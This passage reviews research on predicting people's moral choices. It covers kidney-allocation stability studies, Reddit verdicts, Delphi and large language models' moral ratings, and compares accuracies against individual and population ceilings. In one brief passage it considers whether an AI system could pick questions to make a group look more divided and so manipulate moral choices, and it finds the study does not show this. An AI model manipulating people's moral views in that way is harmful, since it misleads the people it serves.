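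In a simulation, researchers can measure the highest accuracy possible in predicting each person's choices, which they could not do with the Moral Machine data. Wiedeman and colleagues included a predictor that was given each simulated participant's exact weights, so only randomness in the choices could cause errors.

When the weights were skewed, the network did better than the hierarchical model, even though it used no information about the individual participants. Retraining it briefly on eight of a participant's own answers made no significant difference. Both models used extensive information about the population, since the network was trained on data from up to 2,000 other participants and the hierarchical model was given the true group averages and covariances. A model that used only a participant's own answers did worse than the hierarchical model in every population.

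These results show how the methods perform on simulated people who choose according to the equation, so they don't establish that real people choose that way or that eight answers from a real person would be equally unhelpful. If real people differ more than the simulated ones did, their own answers should matter more, as Wiedeman and colleagues also expect.

Sivill tested the hierarchical model on data from a German virtual-reality study. The 201 participants who finished the study drove a simulated car and chose which of two lanes to take, with different people standing in each. The model predicted 82% of held-out decisions correctly and did better than a model that gave everyone the same weights and one that gave every feature the same weight. It predicted better when it allowed people to differ more from the group average than Kim and colleagues had assumed.

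Accuracy reached 85.5% when the model also used participants' stated views on general principles, such as whether protecting oneself should come before protecting others. Sivill averaged these views with the group's weights to get a starting point for each person. The improvement varied considerably with how the data were split. Participants also gave their views after driving, so some may have adjusted them to fit what they had just done. The study doesn't show whether asking the same questions beforehand would work as well.

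The 82% is higher than any score on the Moral Machine data, but the model didn't necessarily capture the drivers better. Their choices may have been easier to predict because their dilemmas had only a few kinds of character, all male. Sivill doesn't report how accurate it would be to always predict the majority answer, or how consistently the drivers would make the same choices again.

Sivill also applied the model to a more varied set of 20 dilemmas, including some about coma patients and bear attacks. The answers came from 224 people in another study. The Moral Machine generates its dilemmas from a list of characters and circumstances, so researchers know which features each one contains. For these 20, Sivill had to decide which features mattered. Accuracy rose as the number of features increased to seven and then fell, and with eleven the estimation no longer converged.

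## Choosing between kidney patients: a separate model for each person

In studies of kidney transplants, researchers asked each participant hundreds of questions and repeated some of them. They can therefore measure how consistent each person is, which they can't do with the Moral Machine data. They can also use the same people's answers to estimate the individual ceiling and to test models fitted to one person at a time.

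Each question describes two imaginary patients who need the same kidney, and the participant chooses who should get it. Neither option amounts to doing nothing, so a reluctance to intervene can't affect the choice as it does in trolley cases.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran two studies in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. In Study One, the patients differed in up to four features: the decades of life they would gain, their child dependents, how much they drank before diagnosis, and their past serious crimes. Study Two used five: years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, expected working hours after the transplant, and obesity. A later study used eight features.

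### Up to twenty answers to the same question

Participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks and judged 60 pairs of patients in each. Most pairs were random combinations of features, but the same six came up in every session, once per session in Study One and twice in Study Two. Boerstler and colleagues changed the order of the patients and features to make the repeats harder to notice. The results cover the people who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in Study One and 52 in Study Two.

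Three of the repeated pairs were meant to be easy. In one, the first patient would gain 20 years of life instead of 5, has two dependents instead of none, has waited longer and isn't overweight. The second patient's only advantage is being able to work 40 hours a week instead of 30. The other three were meant to divide people. In one of these, the first patient has an elderly dependent and has waited two years longer, but the second would gain 20 years instead of 10 and could work twice as many hours.

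The researchers measured stability as the share of a participant's answers to a pair of patients that favoured the one they chose more often. Someone who chose the same patient 17 times out of 20 is 85% stable. The table compares two simple predictors for Study Two. One always predicts the patient most participants chose, and the other predicts the patient that the individual participant chose more often, so its score is the average stability.

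| Repeated pairs | Majority's choice | Participant's own usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs | 99% or more | 99% or more |
| Controversial pair 1 | 63% | 86% |
| Controversial pair 2 (described above) | 53% | 86% |
| Controversial pair 3 | 72% | 88% |

Knowing who the participant is improves prediction accuracy by 16 percentage points on one of the controversial pairs and by more than 30 on another. Most of the disagreement must therefore be between people with fairly settled views. If everyone had the same 53% chance of choosing the more popular patient in the second pair, participants with 20 answers would have given their own more common answer only about 59% of the time.

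Stability directly estimates the individual ceiling, apart from a small upward bias for people who are nearly undecided. Retest agreement is lower than stability. Given the average stability and its variation between participants, two answers from the same person to the same controversial pair would match about 80% of the time, compared with about 54% for answers from two different people.

Some participants were far more consistent than others. On each controversial pair, between 15 and 23 people chose the same patient every time, while three or four split their answers almost evenly. Only 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

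Participants don't seem to have changed their answers because they were rushing. On the controversial pairs, they spent longer on answers that went against their usual choice. On the second pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds on those answers and 9.1 seconds on their usual ones. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the changes either, since the easy pair described above also differs in all five features.

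Boerstler and colleagues fitted a feature-weight model to each participant and measured how close each choice was by the gap between the two patients' scores. On the controversial pairs, participants with a larger gap gave more stable answers (a correlation of 0.43). The fitting method may have produced some of this correlation, because the answers to the repeated pairs helped determine the weights. But evidence-accumulation models predict the same pattern.

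### Changed answers and changed rules

A person can change an answer without changing the rule behind it. Suppose that in the first week Anna gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer, and in the second week to whoever would gain more years of life. On a pair of patients where these rules conflict, her stability is 50%, but her two answers within a session always match. Ben weighs the features the same way in both weeks, considers the two patients equal and picks one at random. His underlying stability is also 50%, but his two answers within a session match only half the time.

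Giving more weight to recent answers would help a model predict Anna's answers but not Ben's. Study Two repeated its six pairs both within and between sessions, so its data could distinguish the two cases, but the stability figures combine both kinds of repeat.

Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changed rules by training a separate model on each participant's answers from each session. The models were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. They then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients (5.76 million in Study Two). Two models of the same participant made the same prediction for about 80% of pairs.

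Some disagreement is inevitable when each model is fitted to only about 60 answers, so the researchers repeated the analysis with simulated participants who followed a fixed list of priorities without error. Models of these participants agreed on about 88% of pairs. Boerstler and colleagues took the gap between real and simulated participants as evidence that real people change their decision-making model between sessions.

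This evidence is weak because real people can make slips while following a fixed rule. Their session models will disagree more, since each learns from different slips. A fairer comparison would give the simulated participants the same error rate as the real ones. Real people may also follow rules that are harder to learn from 60 answers than a list of priorities is.

On the repeated pairs, which allow a comparison without any fitted model, participants agreed with themselves about 80% of the time and with someone else 54% of the time. The difference was much smaller between fitted models. Models of different participants agreed on 73% to 75% of pairs, barely less than models of the same participant did. But the models of different participants each learned from all of a participant's sessions, while the models of the same participant learned from one session each and so were less reliable.

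### How participants say they decide

People's own accounts suggest another reason their answers change. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about how they would allocate kidneys. Each interviewee judged three pairs of patients, including two on which Boerstler and colleagues' participants had often changed their answers.

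Several participants wanted to know more about the patients and said the extra information might change their decision. Someone who imagines a patient's dependents as toddlers one day and teenagers another could reverse their answer while following the same rule.

Four others among the 20 changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while explaining their reasoning. One had ruled out working hours but then began using them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant.

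Half of the participants did not count each unit of a feature equally, for example because they used thresholds. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. Some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

Participants also combined the features in different ways. Some chose by the feature they considered most important and looked at the next only if the patients were close on the first. Others gave each patient a point for every feature in that patient's favour. For two participants, child dependents mattered only if the patient or the children were young.

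A model with one fixed weight per feature can't represent these rules exactly. But when the interviewers described five decision strategies, many participants said that weighing the features was closest to what they did. They could say which features mattered more to them, but not by how much.

These interviews are better evidence of the variety of people's reasoning than of how well that reasoning predicts their choices. Three pairs per person are too few to test a stated rule, and many participants confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. A direct test would use each person's stated rule to predict their answers to new pairs.

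### Fitting a model to each participant

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that can represent many of these rules. The paper compares it with standard models on data from 15 participants in Boerstler and colleagues' Study One and 40 in their Study Two.

In the first stage of their model, the person edits each feature, for example by ignoring it or by reducing the number of dependents to "none" or "some". In the second stage, the person adds up the edited values and compares the totals. In one version of the model, the probability of choosing patient A over patient B is

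$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-D}}, \qquad D = \sum_i \left[h_i(A_i) - h_i(B_i)\right]$$

where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two patients' values on feature i, and hᵢ is the editing rule for that feature. The editing rule for one feature can also depend on the value of another. Logistic regression is the special case in which every rule just multiplies the feature by a fixed weight, so that each extra dependent counts as much as the last.

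Cousins and colleagues derive this form from a few assumptions about how a person's choices relate to each other. One is that the order in which the patients appear makes no difference. Another is that a person's choice probabilities for A against B and for B against C determine the probability for A against C. The researchers acknowledge that real people sometimes violate these assumptions, so the model may be a better description of how someone would like to decide than of how they actually decide.

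The researchers fitted every model separately to each person's answers, about 383 per person in Study One and 330 in Study Two. They trained each model on 70% of the person's answers, tested its predictions on the other 30%, and averaged the results over 20 random splits.

| Model | Accuracy, Study One | Accuracy, Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% |
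| Drift-diffusion | 89% | 88% |
| Bradley-Terry with a neural network | 90% | 78% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% |

In Study Two, the two-stage model correctly predicted about one more answer per person than logistic regression, out of roughly a hundred held out for each person. The drift-diffusion model also used response times, but they did not make it more accurate. With a fixed weight for each feature, the Bradley-Terry equation is the same as logistic regression, so the 78% for Bradley-Terry is not evidence against the equation. Cousins and colleagues scored each patient with a neural network instead of fixed weights, and the network probably had too few answers to learn from.

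If people use thresholds, why does logistic regression do so well? Suppose that a threshold rule gives a patient 0 points for no dependents, 1.5 for one and 1.6 for two, while logistic regression gives 0, 0.8 and 1.6. When two patients differ only in their dependents, the models give these probabilities of choosing the one with more:

| Dependents | Threshold rule | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
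| One against none | 82% | 69% |
| Two against one | 52% | 69% |
| Two against none | 83% | 83% |

Both models predict the same choice in all three cases, so they are equally accurate even though they describe the person's values differently. Their predictions can differ only when other features make the decision close.

Cousins and colleagues also simulated five decision-makers who followed rules based on the interviews. The two-stage model predicted 89% of their choices, and logistic regression predicted 85%. The difference was smaller for real participants, perhaps because they follow such rules less strictly than they say, or because their other inconsistencies hide the effect.

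### Three accounts of participant P4

Participant P4 from Study One was harder to predict than most. The two-stage model got 78% of P4's held-out answers right, logistic regression 76% and a decision tree 70%. The gap between the two-stage model and logistic regression is about two answers, which is smaller than the variation between random splits.

All three models indicate that dependents and drinking mattered most to P4. But in the two-stage model, P4 mainly distinguishes between patients with and without dependents, and considers the decades of life gained only when a patient has no dependents. Logistic regression can't represent either pattern. The decision tree showed both, but only the other two models showed that P4 largely ignored past crimes.

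Suppose both patients have a dependent, and one would gain 20 more years of life than the other. According to the two-stage model, P4 would disregard this difference. Logistic regression has to give it the same weight as it would if neither patient had a dependent. The two models predict P4's choices with accuracy too similar to show which is right, so a researcher would need to ask P4 about pairs of patients for which the models predict different choices.

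It is also unclear why P4 was hard to predict. P4 may answer erratically, or follow a consistent rule that none of the models captures. P4's stability on the repeated pairs would help distinguish these explanations, although there were only six such pairs.

### Comparing the scores with the ceiling

The 90% accuracy and the 86% to 88% stability on controversial pairs come from different questions, so comparing them does not show that the models have exceeded the individual ceiling. Cousins and colleagues removed the repeated pairs, so their scores cover only random ones. Many of those are easy because one patient is better in most of the ways the participant cares about. The stability figures come from three pairs that Boerstler and colleagues selected because people were likely to disagree about them.

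The ceiling for random pairs depends on how many of them are hard. If half were as hard as the controversial pairs and half as easy as the uncontroversial ones, the ceiling would be about 93%. A model with 90% accuracy would then be 93% complete, with chance as the baseline. If only a quarter were hard, the ceiling would be 96% and the model 87% complete. If three quarters were hard, the model would have reached the ceiling. Researchers could estimate the ceiling by repeating a randomly chosen subset of the random pairs.

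Boerstler and colleagues reported that random forests were 91% and 89% accurate in the two studies, while Cousins and colleagues reported 86% and 85%. The choice of pairs may also explain this difference. The earlier analysis, by Boerstler and colleagues, used more of the participants, but it also seems to have included their answers to the repeated pairs. A model that has learned someone's answer to a pair in one session can repeat it when the pair appears in another.

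The majority answer should be the baseline for judging how much the models capture about individuals, but hardly any two participants see the same random pair. A model fitted to another participant is a rough substitute. Models of two different participants give the same answer on about three quarters of pairs, and each model also makes mistakes about its own participant, so another participant's model would be right roughly two thirds of the time. A single model fitted to the whole group would probably do better, so the benefit of a separate model for each person is likely to be less than the 20 or so percentage points this comparison implies.

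### Less stable people and larger errors

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar design with many more people, of whom 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. The patients had eight features, including the chance that their body would reject the kidney. Depending on the pair, participants went against their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, least often when almost every feature favoured the same patient.

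These figures probably make people who completed few sessions look more stable than they were. Each session included every repeated pair twice, so someone with three sessions gave six answers to each pair. A person who answered at random would appear 66% stable after six answers.

The researchers divided participants at the median on how stable their answers to the repeated pairs were and, separately, on how well models fitted to their successive sessions agreed. Of the 404 participants, 147 were in the more stable half on both measures, 153 were in the less stable half on both, and 104 were in the more stable half on only one.

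Keswani and colleagues then trained small neural networks on 80% of each person's answers and tested them on the rest. With one type of network, the error rate for the group that was less stable on both measures was 16 percentage points higher than for the group that was more stable on both, and 11 points higher than for the mixed groups.

Unstable answers limit accuracy, but disagreement between a person's session models doesn't always mean that their moral views changed. If someone follows a constant rule that the session models can't represent, those models may disagree with each other, and the neural network may also predict that person badly. Such people would add to the 16-point gap.

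The number of sessions could also distort the comparison. The researchers scored how well each session's model agreed with the next, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, then added up the scores. Someone with three sessions can score at most 2, while someone with five sessions and moderate agreement of 0.6 each time scores 2.4. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, people with fewer sessions would be more likely to count as unstable. Their neural networks would also have fewer answers to learn from.

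Comparing people in the same half for model agreement partly corrects for these problems. The two mixed groups had similar error rates, about 5 points above the most stable group, so that was the difference between less and more stable answers among people whose session models agreed well. Among those whose models agreed poorly, the difference was about 11 points. This isn't a controlled comparison, because people within each half still differ in model agreement, but it suggests that changed answers matter even apart from the fitted models.

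The study also provides better evidence than Boerstler and colleagues' simulation that some people's rules change. Models of two sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12), which wouldn't be expected if people made only random slips. In three out of four tests, models trained on a single session from the least stable group also made more errors the further ahead they had to predict. Increasing carelessness could explain some of that, however, and Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone don't show why a person changed. The results also leave open which of a person's changing answers an AI system should follow.

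### One model for everyone

Keswani and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on half of the answers pooled from all participants. It received no information about who was answering, and it made more errors than the individual networks in every group. This result fits the evidence of lasting differences between people, but GPT-2 differed from the individual networks in model type as well as training data. Training one of the small networks on everybody's answers would show more clearly how much ignoring who is answering reduces accuracy.

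Surprisingly, GPT-2's error rate was 3 percentage points higher for the most stable group than for the mixed groups, possibly because the most stable people relied on fewer features. If Anna looks only at waiting time and Ben only at dependents, each is easy to predict from their own earlier answers, but a compromise between their rules predicts neither person well.

Asking people which features they use may not reveal how simple their rules are. Participants who completed all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. Those with the most stable answers rated more features as important than their choices suggested. The gap between their ratings and their fitted models was larger than in the less stable groups, but the difference was only borderline significant.

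## Everyday dilemmas described in text

A model of kidney choices starts from a table of each patient's features, but dilemmas that people describe in their own words come without one. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, collected thousands of such stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, a salesperson in an insurance company's uniform comes to the door. The writer, who already has insurance, says "Sorry, not interested" before the visitor can speak, and closes the door. A friend calls this rude, but all seven readers who gave a verdict sided with the writer. To predict such verdicts, a model must identify the details that matter, such as whether the visitor got to speak, and ignore those that don't, such as the kind of insurance.

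*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) separately tested how well language models identify morally relevant features. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 and a group of lay people named these features in short stories, and other people compared the answers in pairs. On 12 stories from published research, the models did as well as the lay people or better. On 12 new stories, which buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, three of the six did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won an estimated 53% of comparisons with the lay answers on the published stories and 41% on the new ones.

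The researchers picked the best of several human answers to each story but used each model's first answer. This favoured the humans in both experiments, so it can't easily explain why the models did worse in the second. Newer models may not have the same weakness, but it probably affected the much smaller models that produced most of the scores below. Those scores are far lower than the 90% that researchers reached on kidney choices.

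### From rules of thumb to Delphi

One early approach was to teach models the unwritten rules that people apply to a story. For *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), crowdworkers read 104,000 one-line situations and wrote 292,000 rules of thumb, such as that it is rude to run a blender at 5 a.m. The researchers trained language models to write rules for new situations, and people rated how relevant these rules were on a scale from 1 to 3. The best model's rules averaged 2.78, compared with 1.25 for rules picked at random. The researchers also scored whether the rules had the right attributes, such as how much social pressure people feel to follow them.

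Neither score measures how well a model predicts anyone's verdict. If someone punches a friend who stole from them, one relevant rule forbids injuring people and another forbids stealing. A model can produce both rules without predicting whom a reader will blame.

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained Delphi to return moral verdicts, using 1.7 million judgments, most of them adapted from Social Chemistry 101. Their online demonstration received over four million queries. Delphi labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports that Delphi matched crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of held-out examples, against 79.5% for GPT-4.

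This score measures how well Delphi predicts labels, not the answers of particular people, and many of the labels are probably uncontroversial. Forbes and colleagues had told their crowdworkers to write rules that would explain the basics of acceptable conduct to a five-year-old. Delphi also reached 86.9% after training on only a thousandth of the examples, which suggests that much of the task is easy. Critics have objected to what the researchers concluded from such scores, but even at face value, 92.8% does not show how well Delphi would predict Anna's view of a dilemma that divides people.

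### The best possible score on Scruples

Lourie and colleagues kept people's disagreements in their dataset, which has about 627,000 verdicts on 32,766 anecdotes. In each verdict, a person blamed the anecdote's author, the other party, everyone or no one, or asked for more information. Lourie and colleagues also made 10,000 pairs of short descriptions of actions and asked crowdworkers which action in each pair was less ethical. For one pair, all five workers said that telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in the library was less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

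To estimate the best possible score, the researchers imagined a predictor given the exact probability of each verdict from a random member of the community. These probabilities are unknown, and half of the anecdotes have eight verdicts or fewer, too few for the larger share to be a reliable estimate. The researchers therefore used the whole collection to estimate how divided readers usually are, and combined this with the verdicts on each anecdote.

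Suppose there are only two verdicts, six of eight readers blame the author, and every possible split in the community was equally likely beforehand. There is then a 91% chance that most of the community blames the author, in which case the ideal predictor is right about six of the eight readers. In the other 9% of cases, it is right about two. Its expected accuracy is 0.91 × 75% + 0.09 × 25%, or about 71%, rather than the raw share of 75%. In simulations with data like the anecdotes, the method came within 1% of the true ceiling.

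The table gives macro-F1 scores for predicting the most common verdict. These scores run from 0 to 1 and count rare verdicts as heavily as common ones. The baseline for completeness here is random guessing, with each verdict guessed in proportion to how common it is.

| Task | Random guesses | Best model | Human | Estimated ceiling | Model's completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of short actions | 0.505 | 0.783 | 0.804 | 0.846 | 82% |
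| Full anecdotes | 0.191 | 0.305 | 0.490 | 0.707 | 22% |

The model came close to the ceiling on short actions but not on full stories. Lourie and colleagues suggest that it had learned basic ethical judgments but had trouble with complicated narratives. That trouble doesn't explain the whole gap, because the stories also have five possible verdicts, some of them rare, while the short actions have only two.

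This is a population ceiling because the ideal predictor uses only people's average judgments. A model that also used data about Anna could predict her verdicts better.

The estimate also treats verdicts as independent, although Reddit users can read earlier comments before posting. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* describes an experiment with similar dilemmas in which some participants saw how a Reddit community had split. These participants were three times as likely as a control group to change their verdict or become less confident in it. If commenters tend to follow the majority, their verdicts will agree more than their private opinions do, and the ceiling for predicting those opinions will be lower than the estimate.

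### Which verdict a Reddit user will give

In *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022) tried to predict the verdicts of individual users of the same forum. They used about 210,000 verdicts by 13,000 people on whether the poster was at fault. Their models took the post's title and some information about the user as input. The simplest version used only the user's ID number, while others used comments the user had written elsewhere, for example by averaging numerical summaries of them.

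The researchers held out data in three ways, and the choice made an enormous difference:

| Held-out verdicts | Always "not at fault" | Model with user's ID | Best model with user's comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known users on known posts | 70% | 85.1% | 86.1% |
| New users on known posts | 70% | 84.3% | 86.0% |
| Known users on new posts | 71% | 66.7% | 69.6% |

A post is "known" if the model saw other people's verdicts on it in training. The 86% therefore depends on the model having learned how other readers judged the same story. On new posts, none of the models was as accurate as always predicting "not at fault". They were better than that rule at recognising when people would blame the poster, but they also predicted blame too often.

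The second row gives a rough estimate of how much information about the user improves prediction. The ID of a user who never appeared in training carries no information, so 84.3% is in effect the score for predicting from the post alone. Adding the user's comments raised the score by 1.7 points.

The population ceiling for these posts in that row is about 84% or higher, 14 points above the accuracy of always predicting "not at fault". So roughly half or more of the models' errors on new posts were avoidable without knowing anything about the user. The models made these errors because they could not predict from the title how the community would react.

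Plepi and colleagues found that predictions were better for conflicts within families than for those between strangers or co-workers, and concluded that personalization helps more when the people in conflict are close. But they compared only models that had information about the user, so verdicts on family conflicts may be easier to predict with or without personalization.

In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) tested which of a user's comments are worth including when predicting that user's judgment of a new post. Their model was 67.0% accurate with no comments. Accuracy fell to 65.9% with all of the user's comments, was 67.1% with five random ones, and rose to 71.4% with the five most similar to the new post.

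A user's comment on a similar conflict is useful because it may show how they judged it. Comments that revealed the user's age, gender or identity raised accuracy only to 67.4%, in line with the Moral Machine finding that background information helps little. Each additional similar comment helped less, since it was less relevant than the last.

The gain of 4.4 points is probably somewhat inflated, because it comes from using five comments, which gave the best result of the six numbers tried. The resulting score is only about a point higher than the score from always predicting "not at fault", which is right about 70% of the time. Neither study reports the score from predicting each user's most common verdict, which would be a harder baseline because some people blame posters much more readily than others.

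Reddit users also choose which posts to comment on. They can skip dilemmas they find difficult, so their verdicts may be easier to predict than those of people who must judge every dilemma they are shown.

### Two hundred people, 300 dilemmas each

Deng, Wang and colleagues removed that choice in *When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?* (AAAI conference, 2026). They drew 600 everyday dilemmas from an existing collection and set aside 120 for testing. Each of 200 participants answered yes or no to 300 dilemmas: 230 from the training set, 60 from the test set and 10 with obvious answers to check attention.

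The researchers first trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the answers of 120 participants. This group model makes the same prediction for everyone. The researchers then made a copy for each person and trained it further on about 200 of that person's answers, mixed with some of the group's to preserve the general patterns it had learned.

The group model correctly predicted 60.2% of individuals' held-out answers, and the personal models, each trained further on 200 answers from one person, predicted 63.4%. A figure caption in the same paper gives the average gain as only 2%, and the paper does not explain the difference. On the group's answers, the personal models did about as well as the group model (59.6% against 59.5%), as one would expect if the extra training had taught them about particular people.

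A score of 60.2% could mean that people disagree a lot or that BERT represents the dilemmas poorly. If the average dilemma split people 70 to 30, for example, the population ceiling would be 70%, and the group model would have achieved only about half of the possible improvement over chance. Each test dilemma probably received about 100 answers, enough to estimate this ceiling well, but Deng and colleagues don't report an estimate.

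The models' poor reading of the dilemmas is at least part of the explanation. The group model's uncertainty about a dilemma was almost unrelated to how divided people were (a correlation of 0.01), and the correlation for the personal models was only 0.13. A stronger language model would probably do better, but there appear to be few published results on how well current models predict specific people's answers to dilemmas like these. Henderson and colleagues also used a small model, from 2019.

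### Where personal training helped

Deng and colleagues sorted the dilemmas into three groups by how divided people were. Both kinds of model were less accurate on more divisive dilemmas. The personal models did slightly worse than the group model on dilemmas with low or medium division, but better on the most divisive ones.

This pattern makes sense. If 95% of people give the same answer, knowing the person can improve accuracy by at most five percentage points, and a model trained on 200 partly inconsistent answers may predict exceptions where there are none. If people split evenly, the group's answers don't help, so even weak information about the person is useful. A model could rely on the group where people agree and on the individual where they don't, much as the hierarchical model of the Moral Machine data did for each feature.

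The paper describes these differences without giving numbers, but the averages imply a substantial gain on divisive dilemmas. If the three groups were equally large and the breakdown covers the same answers as the overall scores, an overall gain of 3.2 points despite losses in the other two groups requires a gain of more than nine points on divisive dilemmas. With the caption's figure instead of 3.2, it would be more than six.

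### Dilemmas chosen to divide two people

In a follow-up, the researchers looked for dilemmas on which the personal models of two participants gave different answers, then compared the two people's actual answers. As a baseline, they used dilemmas selected by a model without this training.

| | Baseline | Personal models |
|---|---|---|
| The two people disagreed | 37% | 43% |
| Of those disagreements, each person answered as predicted | 48% | 77% |

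The personal models were only slightly better at predicting which dilemmas two people would disagree on. When the two people's models gave different answers, the people themselves still agreed 57% of the time. But when the people did disagree, the models correctly predicted who would give which answer in 77% of cases, compared with 50% by guessing. A group model can't make this distinction because it predicts the same answer for both people. The 77% result is therefore better evidence than the small gain in overall accuracy that the personal models had learned something about individuals.

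The same figures imply an accuracy on these dilemmas of about 62% for the personal models, close to their 63.4% overall, and 49% for the baseline. This is because exactly one of the two models is right when two people agree, both are right when the people disagree as predicted, and neither is right when they disagree the other way round.

In the follow-up, the models only selected questions on which two people were likely to differ anyway. A system could use such a selection to make a group look more divided than it is, but the study doesn't show that anyone's opinion changed. Its design therefore doesn't support Deng and colleagues' conclusion that AI systems can manipulate moral choices.

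### How consistent people are about everyday dilemmas

Deng and colleagues did not ask anyone the same question twice, so the individual ceiling for their participants is unknown. If those participants were as consistent as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's were about trolley-type dilemmas, the ceiling would be between 84% and 91%. The increase from 60.2% to 63.4% would then close 10% to 13% of the gap between the group model and the ceiling.

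The closest thing to a retest on everyday dilemmas comes from the control group in the experiment on controversy. These participants read a dilemma from Reddit, gave a verdict and a confidence rating, chose a topic label for the dilemma, and then answered the first two questions again. They changed the verdict or became less confident in 5.3% of cases, so they kept the same verdict at least 94.7% of the time. But they surely remembered their first answers, which they had given moments earlier. Repeating the questions after a week or more would probably produce fewer matching verdicts and a more realistic ceiling for a model that has to predict answers people have not just given.

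## Large language models and the average moral judgment

Researchers predicted Reddit verdicts by training small language models on thousands of earlier ones. A much larger model seemed to match people's average moral ratings with far fewer examples. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) tested text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 from November 2022. They showed it 16 scenarios with people's ratings, then asked it to rate 464 others from five published papers, including stealing a parking space and saving a person from an oncoming car. On a scale from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral), the model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's averages.

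The scenarios were already public, so the model could have read them during training. To check this, the researchers gave it the beginning of a scenario and let it write the rest. *How are those AI participants doing anyway?* explains that the model's endings differed from the originals, which is evidence against word-for-word memorization. The model could still have learned from similar scenarios or discussions of these.

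Dillion and colleagues called their result "just one anecdote" and described some exceptions. Unlike people, the model did not condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. The researchers suspect that language models do well when obvious features, such as a clear victim, determine the judgment, and less well when intuitions conflict. They also warned that a language model can stand in for only one participant, because it tends to reduce a range of opinions to the most common one.

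### What a high correlation can hide

A correlation with average ratings doesn't show whether the model's ratings are too high or too low overall, whether they are too extreme, or how much people disagree. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder and colleagues, 2025) provides data to check all three. Schröder and colleagues collected new ratings from 374 Americans, about half of whom rated 30 of the same scenarios in nearly the original wording. They also had GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) rate each scenario ten times.

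GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated at 0.99 with people's average ratings, but they were more extreme in 29 of the 30 scenarios and differed from the averages by a mean of 0.9 points. For example, people gave a man who whipped his pony for breaking loose an average rating of −2.0, and the model gave him −3.6.

A predictor could get nearly all of the 0.99 correlation just by telling good actions from bad ones, because people's average ratings were all either 2.4 and above or about −2 and below. The table compares GPT-4o-mini with a rule that rates every good action +3 and every bad one −3. The last column is the typical (root-mean-square) error in predicting one participant's rating, calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

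| Predictor | Correlation with average ratings | Typical error for one person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 1.9 points |
| +3 for good actions, −3 for bad ones | 0.99 | 1.7 points |
| People's exact averages | 1.00 | 1.6 points |

The two-value rule predicts individuals slightly better than the language model. The model's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at about 0.56 among the 14 bad actions and close to zero among the 16 good ones. The 464 scenarios that Dillion and colleagues used varied more in seriousness, so the two-value rule would probably do worse on them. But the 0.95 correlation they reported must also come partly from the easy distinction between good and bad.

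The last row of the table is equivalent to a population ceiling, and its 1.6 points of error reflect disagreement between people. Asking the model the same question repeatedly doesn't reproduce this disagreement. The standard deviation of its ten answers was below 0.3 points in 29 of the 30 scenarios, while that of people's answers ranged from 1.0 to 2.4.

Matthew Grizzard and colleagues found a similar pattern with text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o (May 2024), according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). They compared the models' predictions with 940 people's average ratings of 60 situations. The correlation was high, but the predictions clearly differed from people's averages for 52 of the situations. The models rated good and neutral actions too favorably and bad ones too harshly, and used little of the scale.

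A researcher could correct ratings that are uniformly too extreme by shrinking them towards the middle. But if a model gives almost every bad action the same rating, no rescaling can recover how bad people think each one is.

### Changing a few words

Schröder and colleagues also wrote a second version of each scenario, with similar wording but a different meaning. In "Cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him", they changed "shame" to "shave". In another scenario, taking a shortcut to win a marathon became running on the course to win it. The other half of the participants rated these versions.

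People changed their ratings by an average of 2.2 points. The models changed theirs much less, and their agreement with people fell:

| Model | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in the model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

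GPT-3.5-Turbo dates from 2023 and the other three models from 2024. Centaur is a version of Llama that researchers trained further on data from psychology experiments.

People's average ratings of the original scenarios correlated at 0.54 with their ratings of the new ones. So a predictor that ignored the changes and returned the original average ratings would have done as well as GPT-4o-mini and better than GPT-3.5-Turbo. Llama and Centaur did only slightly better than this predictor would have.

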